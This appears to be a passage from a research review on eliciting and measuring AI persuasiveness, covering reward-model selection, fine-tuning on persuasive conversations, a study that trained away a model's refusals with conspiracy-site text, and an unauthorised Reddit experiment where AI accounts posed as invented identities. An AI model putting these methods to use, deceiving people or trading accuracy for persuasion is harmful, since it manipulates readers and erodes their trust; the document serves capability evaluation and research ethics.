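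A signature is harder to dismiss as evidence of persuasion than an attitude rating, but it carries less information because a person either signs or doesn't. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can be as high as 50 percentage points, so detecting a 5-point difference between two models could take nearly 1,600 people per group, compared with about 200 for attitude ratings.

Choosing examples by signatures would also give a different set than choosing them by attitude change. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). They also found no significant correlation in their second experiment, which compared eight strategies. A prompt to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at winning signatures, with an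 effect of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies.

A modest correlation could have gone unnoticed because there were so few conditions and most strategies did about equally well on signatures. But the researchers also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the effect on signing was mainly among existing supporters. This suggests that a model trained on attitude change would learn to win over non-supporters, whereas one trained on signatures would learn to get supporters to act. An evaluator has to decide which skill to measure before collecting examples.

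Online platforms have far more outcomes to learn from. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to write adverts for Meta. Meta's advertisers had often tried several texts with the same picture and target audience, so the researchers could attribute differences in clicks to the wording. They assembled about seven million pairs of texts, each shown at least 2,000 times, and trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair would get more clicks.

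On new pairs, the reward model was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even this small edge made its predictions useful as the reward for RL. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, the click rate was about 3.3% for adverts from the RL-trained model and about 3.1% for those from a model that had only imitated selected adverts.

Clicks are themselves a substitute for sales, which are what most advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues decided against measuring purchases and similar actions because they are rare and so "far noisier". Evaluators of persuasion face the same choice, because the outcomes that matter most, such as votes, tend to be the hardest to collect in bulk.

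Jiang and colleagues describe the training as a single round of offline RL, meaning that the model learned from past records and did not receive results for its own adverts during training. They suggest feeding those results back to the model as a next step. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a model live on measured attitude change, and a company with a large platform could do so without publishing anything.

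### The limits of consent

Participants in the survey experiments agreed to take part and learned more about the study afterwards, but researchers still concealed some things from them. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. In the study of human persuaders, participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Research boards approved both studies.

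Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion without users' consent on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. According to The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, roughly one for every 13 comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

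The researchers argued that the subject mattered so much to society that such a study was crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent is low-risk. Reddit responded with what 404 Media describes as formal legal demands. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) calls the episode a landmark for research ethics.

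Paid survey participants have a reason to keep reading, so their reactions may not match those of people who meet an AI in ordinary life. The forum avoided this problem, but its deltas would be poor training data even if everyone had consented. There is no control group, and the people who awarded the deltas had asked for their views to be challenged. Deltas also reward who the author claims to be as well as the argument, so a model trained on the winning comments could learn to invent a suitable life story.

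Consent would not remove every objection to live training. Volunteers and ethics boards can judge a fixed set of instructions in advance, but RL keeps changing the model and may lead it to tactics that nobody approved. The trainer also can't rely on listeners to object. In their comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. A responsible trainer would probably have to check messages before sending them, which would add to the delay.

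Researchers may be unable to share even the examples they have collected properly. The UK AI Security Institute's policy prevented Hackenburg and colleagues from sharing most of their transcripts. Many contain personal data, and transcripts labelled with their effects could help someone with bad intentions train a more persuasive model, although an outside evaluator with good intentions wants them for the same purpose.

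### Whether the change lasts

Most of these measurements take place minutes after the conversation. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again a month later, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Much less of the persuasive effect remains after longer gaps. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their comparison of AI and human persuaders, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

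Immediate change could still be a good enough score if all effects faded at the same rate, since the most persuasive model would stay the most persuasive. The researchers had some reason to expect AI's effects to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may leave listeners less time to think of objections, and attitudes formed with little thought tend not to last. Yet AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. This is mildly reassuring, but it compares AI with people, and two versions of the same model might still change rank as their effects fade.

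Checking whether persuasion lasts would take many participants. AI's lead over the human persuaders shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 by the follow-up. If the standard deviation is 21 points, a study would need about 220 people per group to detect the original lead and about 3,100 to detect the smaller one. It would also have to recruit extra people at the start, because only 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in the attitude studies answered the follow-up.

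Lasting persuasion matters more for some harms than for others. If a campaign reaches voters the day before an election, its effect only has to last until the polls close, so an immediate rating is close to the right measure. To measure a slow shift in public opinion, the evaluator would have to wait months for each score, and might also need to test repeated conversations, since people can return to a chatbot as often as they like.

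## What happened when models were trained on measured attitude change?

A trainer who cannot get a new human score for every answer can run one very large experiment, save the conversations and each listener's ratings, and train on them afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their 2025 political experiments. They used the records both as examples for a model to imitate and as data for a reward model, then tested both methods on new participants. Imitation made almost no difference. The reward model made two open models about a third more persuasive, but it did much less for commercial models, which were already more persuasive.

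### The three studies

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and produced 76,977 sets of ratings from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part in more than one study.

| Study | Participants | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,560 | 13, the smallest with half a billion weights | Compare models of different sizes and collect conversations for training |
| 2 | 27,605 | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | Test SFT and the reward model |
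| 3 | 19,812 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | Test the reward model on more commercial models |

Each participant received one of 707 political positions at random, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated their agreement before and after exchanging messages with a model for two to ten turns. The model was instructed to argue for the position without revealing that it was trying to persuade. People in the control group talked with a model about harmless topics such as cats or office work.

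Study 1 measured how persuasive the models were before persuasion training. The researchers gave most of the open models, whose weights anyone can download, the same generic chat training, so that these models differed mainly in size. The effect ranged from 1.2 points for the smallest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, to 8.7 points for the largest, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. Across the studies, a tenfold increase in the computation used to build one of these models was associated with an effect about 1.8 points larger.

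The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models that their developers had trained further. In Study 3, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. They could not see what OpenAI had changed. But the gap is about twice what they would expect from a tenfold increase in computation, so a developer's general training can change a model's persuasiveness substantially.

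### Picking conversations to imitate

To find the most persuasive conversations from Study 1 for SFT, Hackenburg and colleagues first dropped every conversation with the six weakest models. These models' average effects were smaller than that of a single 200-word message from GPT-4o (about 6 points).

They then fitted a statistical model to the remaining conversations to predict each participant's final attitude from their initial attitude, the issue, how confident they were, how much the issue mattered to them, and personal details such as age, party and trust in AI. The residual is the actual final attitude minus the predicted one. For example, a participant with a predicted final attitude of 55 and an actual one of 75 has a residual of +20. The researchers kept the quarter of conversations with the largest positive residuals.

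This left 10,302 conversations. The researchers trained the two Llama models on 9,270 of them for three epochs and held back the other 1,032 for testing.

### Building the reward model

The reward model was trained on far more of the data, 56,283 conversations, including those that had failed to persuade. The researchers cut each conversation off after every turn, so a seven-turn conversation became seven examples of different lengths. They trained GPT-4o to predict from each example how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

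The researchers also trained the model to predict the participant's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would later rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. The researchers had no direct use for these predictions, but included them to discourage overfitting, in which a model memorises quirks of its training data and predicts new cases badly.

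In the live experiments, the reward model chose from 12 candidate replies at each turn in Study 2 and from 20 in Study 3.

Hackenburg and colleagues don't report the reward model's predictive accuracy in their account of how they trained it, so the main evidence that it works is the effect on people when it chooses the replies. This is also the more useful test for an evaluator, because a model could predict the outcomes of past conversations well and still choose poorly among twelve similar replies.

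Collecting the 56,283 conversations again would cost about £101,000 in wages, at the nine minutes per conversation and £12 an hour used earlier for live training. But this is a one-time cost, and the researchers used reward-model selection with seven different models.

### The results on open models

Study 2 tested four versions of each Llama model: with SFT, with the reward model, with both, and with neither. The table gives their effects in percentage points compared with the control group. Participants who left before giving a final rating are counted as having no change in attitude.

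| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic chat training only | 5.72 | 7.42 |
| SFT | 6.47 | 7.56 |
| Reward model | 8.57 | 9.45 |
| SFT and reward model | 8.76 | 9.60 |

In the main analysis, which leaves out people without a final rating, the reward model added an average of 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75) to a baseline of 7.3. SFT added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69, p = .230), and a difference at least this large would appear about 23% of the time even if SFT had no effect. Combining the two methods had no detectable effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.

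Hackenburg and colleagues highlight the smaller model, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 with the reward model, compared with about 8.5 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the same study. In the press release *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) warn that fine-tuning can make a small model that anyone can download as persuasive as a huge commercial one.

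That description is misleading about where the gain came from. SFT was the only persuasion training that changed the small model's weights, and it had no detectable effect on average. The small model matched GPT-4o when paired with a fine-tuned GPT-4o that scored every candidate. Someone working from a laptop would need a smaller reward model, and the experiment did not test whether one would work as well. The conversations needed to train it are also not public.

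For elicitation, though, selection has an advantage because it cannot have taught the small model anything. The model wrote every reply that participants saw, in at most twelve attempts each, so it could already produce the better replies. The experiment does not show that the small model could identify them, because GPT-4o did the choosing. An evaluator who wants to know what a determined group could achieve should count the result of the whole system, but the 9 points overstate what the small model can do alone.

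The prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence brought a gain similar to the reward model's with very little effort, so an evaluator should try different prompts before training a reward model. An evaluator can also use both, because the Llama models gained from the reward model even though the researchers had already given them varied instructions.

### Why imitation may have added so little

The statistical adjustment removed much of the bias from participants' starting attitudes, but it could not remove the luck in a single person's response. Three quantities determine how much better the selected conversations really are:

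gain ≈ i × r × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality across conversations, r is the correlation between the score used for selection and true quality, and i is how many standard deviations above average the selected conversations score. The formula assumes quality and noise both follow bell curves.

As an illustration, suppose that true quality varies by 3 points and noise by 18. Nobody has measured the first figure. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 18²) ≈ 18.2, so r = 3 / 18.2 ≈ 0.164. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the middle. Keeping only the top tenth of conversations gives

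1.75 × 0.164 × 3 ≈ 0.9 points.

With perfect scores the gain would be more than 5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues kept the top quarter, for which i is 1.27, so on the same assumptions the gain is only about 0.6 points. Their noise may have been somewhat lower, because the standard errors in their analysis imply that unexplained variation between participants was about 15 points. That would raise the gain to about 0.75. A model that imitated the selected conversations perfectly should improve on the pool's average conversation by about that much, and a less faithful imitator by less. The measured gain of 0.26 points, with an interval that reaches 0.69, fits this account reasonably well.

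Noise cannot fully explain why SFT helped the smaller Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B, so little. The models whose conversations passed the first filter had average effects of roughly 6 to 9 points, compared with 5.2 for Llama-3.1-8B in the same study. Even a random sample of their conversations should have been better than its own, yet SFT raised its effect by only 0.75 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The model may have learned the style of stronger persuaders without learning to choose the right fact or answer an unexpected objection. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a similar result with code critiques, when their locked model made limited progress by imitating GPT-4's excellent explanations.

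The SFT comparison also mixes the effect of SFT with the effect of different prompting. According to the supplement, only the Llama versions without SFT received one of the eight sets of persuasion instructions, and the number of participants assigned to each set is consistent with this. Some of those sets worked better than the plain instruction and others worked worse, so it is unclear whether the difference in prompting made SFT look better or worse. The reward-model comparison doesn't have this problem, because the versions with and without the reward model received the same kind of prompt.

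The reward model learned from equally noisy ratings but used them differently. SFT trains a model to copy everything in each selected conversation, including whatever was irrelevant or harmful to its success. A reward model learns which features of replies tend to precede larger changes of attitude across all the conversations, including the failures that SFT discards. Over thousands of cases, the luck of individual listeners partly averages out. The reward model also chooses a reply at every turn, so it can apply what it has learned several times in one conversation.

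### How much can best-of-k selection gain?

The same formula describes the choice between candidate replies. Here σ is the spread in true persuasiveness among the candidates at one turn, and r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true persuasiveness. The remaining factor is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which depends only on k, the number of candidates.

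| Candidates (k) | Expected maximum, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Suppose the true effects of the candidates at each turn have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.2 with the reward model's scores. Choosing the best of 12 then gains 1.63 × 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.33 points. If the gains add up over seven turns, the total is 2.3 points, very close to what the Llama models gained. This does not show that the assumed numbers are right, because a standard deviation of half a point and a correlation of 0.4 would give the same total. Only the product of the two can be estimated from the experiment.

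The example does show that a reward model can be useful without being very accurate. With a correlation of 0.2, it would pick the better of two candidates only about 56% of the time, close to the 57% that Jiang and colleagues achieved with their model of advert clicks.

Generating more candidates soon becomes an inefficient way to improve the result. Going from 12 to 20 raises the expected gain by about 15%, and going from 12 to 100 raises it by about 54% but requires more than eight times as much text. Doubling either the reward model's accuracy or the variety of the candidates would double the gain.

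Hackenburg and colleagues got weaker results on commercial models. In Study 2, the reward model changed the average effect of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 by −0.08 points (p = .864). In Study 3, it added 0.80 points across four commercial models (p < .001). Giving the larger study more weight, the researchers put the average gain at 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. They suggest that models their developers have already trained extensively give less varied replies, so the reward model has less to choose between.

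Study 3's use of 20 candidates is unlikely to explain why only that study found a gain, because it should have made only a small difference. The true gain could easily have been the same in both studies, because Study 2's estimate was imprecise. Study 2 had about 4,000 participants in this comparison, compared with nearly 18,000 in Study 3, and its 95% interval ran from −1.05 to 0.88.

The explanation about consistent replies is plausible but hard to confirm from the reward model's own scores. Hackenburg and colleagues support it by comparing how widely the scores varied for each model, but similar scores could mean either that the replies were equally persuasive or that the reward model could not detect the differences. There is some reason to suspect the second, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o and was scoring replies from GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which the researchers think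 are considerably larger. If better human data would make its scores more accurate, an evaluator could be underestimating how persuasive these models can be.

Hackenburg and colleagues call their results on the small Llama model a likely lower bound on what the method can do. All the candidates at a given turn came from the same instructions, so a system told to use personal stories could choose the best of twelve stories but could not switch to a statistic. The researchers did this to separate the effect of selection from the effect of prompting. Drawing candidates from several prompts would give the reward model a more varied set to choose from and should increase the gain, although they did not test this.

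The researchers also tested whether knowing more about the listener helps. For half of the participants, the reward model received details such as age, political party, initial attitude and the reasons the person had given for it. The average benefit of this and two other ways of personalising the conversation was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than 1 point in any study. Most of what a reward model can exploit therefore seems to be persuasive to people in general.

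Best-of-k selection also leaves the persuading model unchanged, whereas RL would use the same scores to train it. RL could teach the model to write better replies than any of the twelve it writes now, but it could also teach the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### More facts and less accuracy

To find out what the persuasive models were doing differently, Hackenburg and colleagues counted factual claims. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 of them from about 91,000 conversations, and a version with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for a sample of 198 messages. Their counts correlated with the AI's at 0.87 and their accuracy ratings at 0.84, so the automated figures are probably good enough for comparing groups of conversations.

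Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of attitude change. The researchers estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the explainable differences between all their experimental conditions, and 75% among models trained by their developers.

The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so the 0.30 points are not necessarily what a model would gain by adding one more fact. An instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident or answer objections more directly, and those changes could account for some of the persuasive effect.

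This explanation would account for only a small part of the reward model's gain. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, these would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, or 15%. In Study 3 the commercial models made about 0.32 more claims, which would account for a similar share of their 0.80-point gain. The reward model must therefore have been selecting mostly for something else, perhaps better-chosen facts or replies that dealt with what the listener had just said. Participants also reported learning more when it chose the replies, which would fit with better-chosen facts.

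Gains in persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100, and 81% of claims overall did. On the Llama models, the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while SFT raised it by 4.89. On the commercial models, the reward model did little to increase persuasion and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

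How the researchers chose the data could plausibly explain the improvement from SFT. They had removed the conversations of the six weakest models, which were mostly small, and larger models tended to be more accurate when their training was the same. The Llama models may therefore have learned more careful habits from the remaining conversations. The difference in prompting could also have contributed, because instructions to provide many facts sometimes made models less accurate. With those instructions, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions.

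If false claims are persuasive in themselves, a reward model trained on attitude change would learn to favour them. To test whether they are, the researchers told one version of Llama-3.1-405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than when the same model was told only to provide information. It was also 0.73 points less persuasive, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .157).

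This is a weak test of whether lying works, because the instruction to fabricate produced so few extra falsehoods. It does suggest that inviting a model to lie is not an easy way to make it more persuasive. The researchers also compared all their experimental conditions and found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims. They lean towards the view that inaccuracy is a by-product of having to produce many facts.

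Nothing in the reward model's training penalised falsehood. An evaluator who trains on attitude change alone will measure persuasion by whatever means the model uses, and needs to check accuracy separately to know how much of it was honest. In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate. Across all conversations, they made an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

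### Learning from pairs of arguments

A trainer can also use human outcomes without building a separate reward model. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of arguments so that it became more likely to produce the one in each pair that had changed someone's mind more. They used a variant of the DPO method that worked on password-locked models.

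The researchers started with a model already altered to refuse less often, but it still refused an instruction to write more persuasively. Training it on text from conspiracy websites overcame the remaining refusals. They then used SFT on a set of persuasive arguments published by Anthropic, and finally trained on pairs of arguments from the same set. Both arguments in a pair supported the same claim, and readers' ratings before and after reading determined which one was treated as better.

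In the test, 835 Americans each read short texts on ten political issues. Different groups read texts from the model after each of the three stages, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts. The table shows the average change in attitude on the study's own rating scale, so its figures can't be compared with the percentage points above.

| Text | Average change |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
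| After conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| After SFT on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| After training on pairs | 0.185 |

SFT increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations (p = .006), and training on pairs added another 0.03 (p = .807). This seems to reverse what Hackenburg and colleagues found, since nearly all of the gain here came from imitation rather than from the method that used human outcomes.

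The models' different starting abilities help reconcile the SFT results. The Llama models in the British experiments could already hold a conversation and argue a case when told to, so they had little to learn from more examples. Dalmiere and colleagues applied SFT to a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website. They did not select the SFT arguments for having changed anyone's mind, so the training may have worked mainly by showing the model what a persuasive argument looks like. They also changed the model's instructions between the two training stages, from giving an opinion to increasing persuasiveness, and the new instructions may have produced some of the gain.

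The result for pairs is inconclusive. The averages and spreads imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.06 for the added effect, so the true gain could have been nearly as large as SFT's 0.076. Dalmiere and colleagues warn against concluding that the method has no benefit. They suggest that the model may already have learned most of what it could from the data during SFT. Noise could also explain the lack of a clear gain, because the winning argument in a pair may have won only because its reader was more receptive.

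There are other reasons to treat the study's results with caution. The researchers did not register their plan in advance. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, although a single message from GPT-4o moved British participants by about 6 points. A supplementary analysis also found that GPT-4's texts did much better than neutral ones among people with typical starting attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages for the two kinds of text.

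More readers per text would make the winners of such pairs more reliable. Dalmiere and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Singh and colleagues (2024) searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author, posted at about the same time and similar in meaning, where one tweet had received many more likes. Singh and colleagues used the resulting 1.57 million pairs to train a small model to rewrite text more persuasively. Likes reflect many readers instead of one, but people can like a message they already agree with, so a model trained on these pairs may learn to please supporters without changing anyone's mind.

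## Can human persuaders supply the demonstrations?

An evaluator could also fine-tune a model to imitate people who persuaded other people. There are large written records of persuasion attempts, and some show whether each attempt worked. But the people would have to be at least as persuasive as the model, and in large text-based experiments, recent frontier models have been more persuasive than every group of experts researchers have compared them with.

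### What verifies each record

The largest record comes from r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where posters award deltas to commenters who change their minds. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) studied these discussions and released a collection that researchers still use. It covers every thread from January 2013 to August 2015 (*ARGUS*, 2026), with 20,626 posts and 1,260,266 comments (*I understand your perspective*, 2026). All of them predate modern language models, so an evaluator can be sure that people wrote them.

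*Change My View?* (2026) points out that only the original poster's delta counts in this data, and that a yes-or-no mark almost certainly misses smaller changes of mind. Tan and colleagues found that success also varied with the order in which people joined a discussion and how much they went back and forth with the poster. A comment may therefore have won partly because of its timing, which a model can't learn from the text. But when Tan and colleagues compared similar replies to the same opinion, the language also helped predict which one succeeded. Pairs like these would probably make better training data than winning comments alone, because both replies addressed the same reader.

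For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 conversations between pairs of online workers. One worker, chosen at random, tried to persuade the other to donate part of their task pay to Save the Children. The persuaders received strategy tips and example sentences. Afterwards, both workers privately entered how much they wanted to give, and 54% of those being persuaded gave something.

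A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a delta, and the persuaders did not choose their audience because roles were assigned at random. But there was no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have donated without the conversation. The number could be high, since 42% of the persuaders also donated, although they are not a fair control group because they had just spent about ten turns arguing for the charity.

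It is also unclear which tactics in these conversations worked. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) recounts that Wang and colleagues tested ten strategies on 252 of the conversations and found a significant link to donations for only one, giving practical information about how to donate. If no strategy worked at all, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm with probability

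1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

The 2026 study labelled the strategies in all 1,017 conversations. These strategies predicted donations only weakly, and appeals to guilt seemed to reduce them. Fine-tuning a model on the conversations that ended in a donation would mostly teach it to write like amateurs whose listeners may have given for other reasons.

Transcripts of competitive debates feature more skilled speakers, but judges usually decide the winner by which side argued better, so a win doesn't show that any listener changed their mind.

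*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the best-verified human records. Before the main experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 British adults argued for policy positions in 9,475 conversations. Listeners rated their agreement before and after each conversation, and the most persuasive people advanced. Selecting persuaders rather than individual conversations averages out some of the luck, although eight conversations per person is a small sample. The researchers have published only 24 transcripts from the whole project, so an outside evaluator can't train on the rest.

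### A model trained on winning comments

The University of Zurich's unauthorised experiment on r/ChangeMyView directly tested human demonstrations. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes three kinds of AI commenter that they assigned to posts at random. The first was GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had earned deltas. The second used a mix of models without this fine-tuning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B) and saw only the post. The third used the same mix but also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

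For each post the system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner before it went online.

| Commenter | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| People on the forum | 3% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on winning comments | 9% |
| Ordinary models, post only | 17% |
| Ordinary models with personal details | 18% |

The fine-tuned model succeeded more often than about 89% of regular users and 75% of those with a long record of winning deltas. But it was only about half as successful as the models not trained on human comments.

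The difference could be much smaller than it looks. Only 478 posts remained in the analysis, and if the three groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from less than 1 point to about 15. The groups also differed in more than training, because none received comments from ordinary GPT-4o alone. Claude or Llama may have been better at this task, or the model that picked the drafts may have chosen better among those from ordinary models. The researchers had also commented on 1,061 posts and discarded those later deleted. If some kinds of comment made deletion more likely, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable. The Decoder reports that the researchers scrapped the study after the backlash.

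With those caveats, the result is no evidence that imitating successful human comments makes a capable model more persuasive, and imitation may have made GPT-4o less persuasive.

Earlier systems had more to gain from human demonstrations because they needed examples to hold a sensible conversation about donating at all. *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) describes a donation chatbot with separate components for classifying what the user said, choosing the next move and writing the reply, each trained on the conversations that Wang and colleagues collected. In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on human demonstrations and used RL to make it less repetitive and more consistent. People preferred it to earlier dialogue models on the donation task.

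By 2024, ordinary prompting had caught up with at least one purpose-built system. In *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (2024), crowd workers playing receptive users gave GPT-3.5 an average of 4.0 for persuasiveness and an older modular chatbot 3.7. They also rated GPT-3.5 much more honest (3.9 versus 2.6). These ratings are opinions about the chatbots, and the comparison does not show whether anyone's attitude changed.

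### Experts against frontier models

After the tournament, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with five groups of human persuaders. All of them argued for the same ten British policy positions, which the debaters had voted the ones they could argue best. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were prompted to concentrate on information. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

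| Persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | £24 an hour plus bonuses, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour plus bonuses, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
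| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | As above, plus 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best performers in every group except the first could also win up to £1,000. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

The tournament performers did 2.5 points better than the random group, but talent probably doesn't explain all of that. Skill within a group had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so even perfectly selecting the top tenth would gain only about 1.75 × 0.7 ≈ 1.2 points. Practice and larger bonuses may account for much of the rest. An evaluator commissioning human demonstrations might therefore gain more by spending money on preparing persuaders than on searching for talented ones.

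The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its prompt. It also showed them how far each of their listeners had moved and what the AI would have written at any point in the conversation. Coached debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). People, too, seem to gain little from studying better demonstrations, at least in eight hours. The 4.1-point gap after coaching compares the debaters with AI in the same study. Measured the same way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points. The table gives 4.6 because it uses an average across studies.

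No individual persuader clearly matched AI either. The highest of the researchers' 318 estimates of individual ability, which counted coached debaters twice, was 9.9 points, compared with AI's average of 13.9 in the same two studies. However, each person had only a few conversations, so the statistical method pulled every estimate towards the average for that person's group, which would have hidden an exceptional persuader. When the researchers repeated the analysis without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly higher than AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

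AI also outperformed humans at raising donations. In a separate study, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p. More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who gave also gave more.

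The format may have held the human persuaders back. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply, and canvassers' experience may not transfer well to a chat window. But an evaluator collecting demonstrations would face the same difficulty, because the demonstrations have to be text.

### Matching human length and speed

AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed AI to roughly the debaters' pace in one condition, delaying each reply by about 92 seconds and asking for shorter messages.

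The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose E is 54 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first quarter of its conversations. Its next target is (54 − 0.25 × 60) / 0.75 = 52 words. Adjusting the target this way brings the model's overall average close to the debaters' but doesn't match the lengths of individual messages.

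Under these limits, AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive on average. AI without the limits was 4.2 points more persuasive than AI with them. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

This is a serious problem for training on expert transcripts, because SFT copies the length of the examples along with their arguments. The model would learn to write about 54 words at a time, though it would not learn the 95-second wait, which comes from typing and thinking rather than from the text. If length mattered most, a model trained this way could lose much of its persuasive effect even if it learned every tactic the debaters used. An evaluator who tested only the fine-tuned version would then underestimate the original model.

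Longer replies may help because they have room for more facts. AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limits on speed and length, and about 12 with them. Listeners rated the limited version's arguments much weaker and said they had learned much less from it. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and the researchers say they cannot tell from their data why more claims go with more persuasion.

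The tie suggests that experts were also doing something else well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so the debaters must have gone from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better. In an analysis that included the restricted AI, human persuaders were 1.4 points ahead of AI for the same number of claims, though this could be chance (−0.1 to 3.0, p = .07). Debaters may choose claims that suit the listener, or make better use of each one. If so, their transcripts contain tactics that a model could learn, but the trainer would have to teach those tactics without also teaching brevity. One untested option is to have the model rewrite each expert reply at the model's usual length before training.

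### Why other studies find smaller gaps

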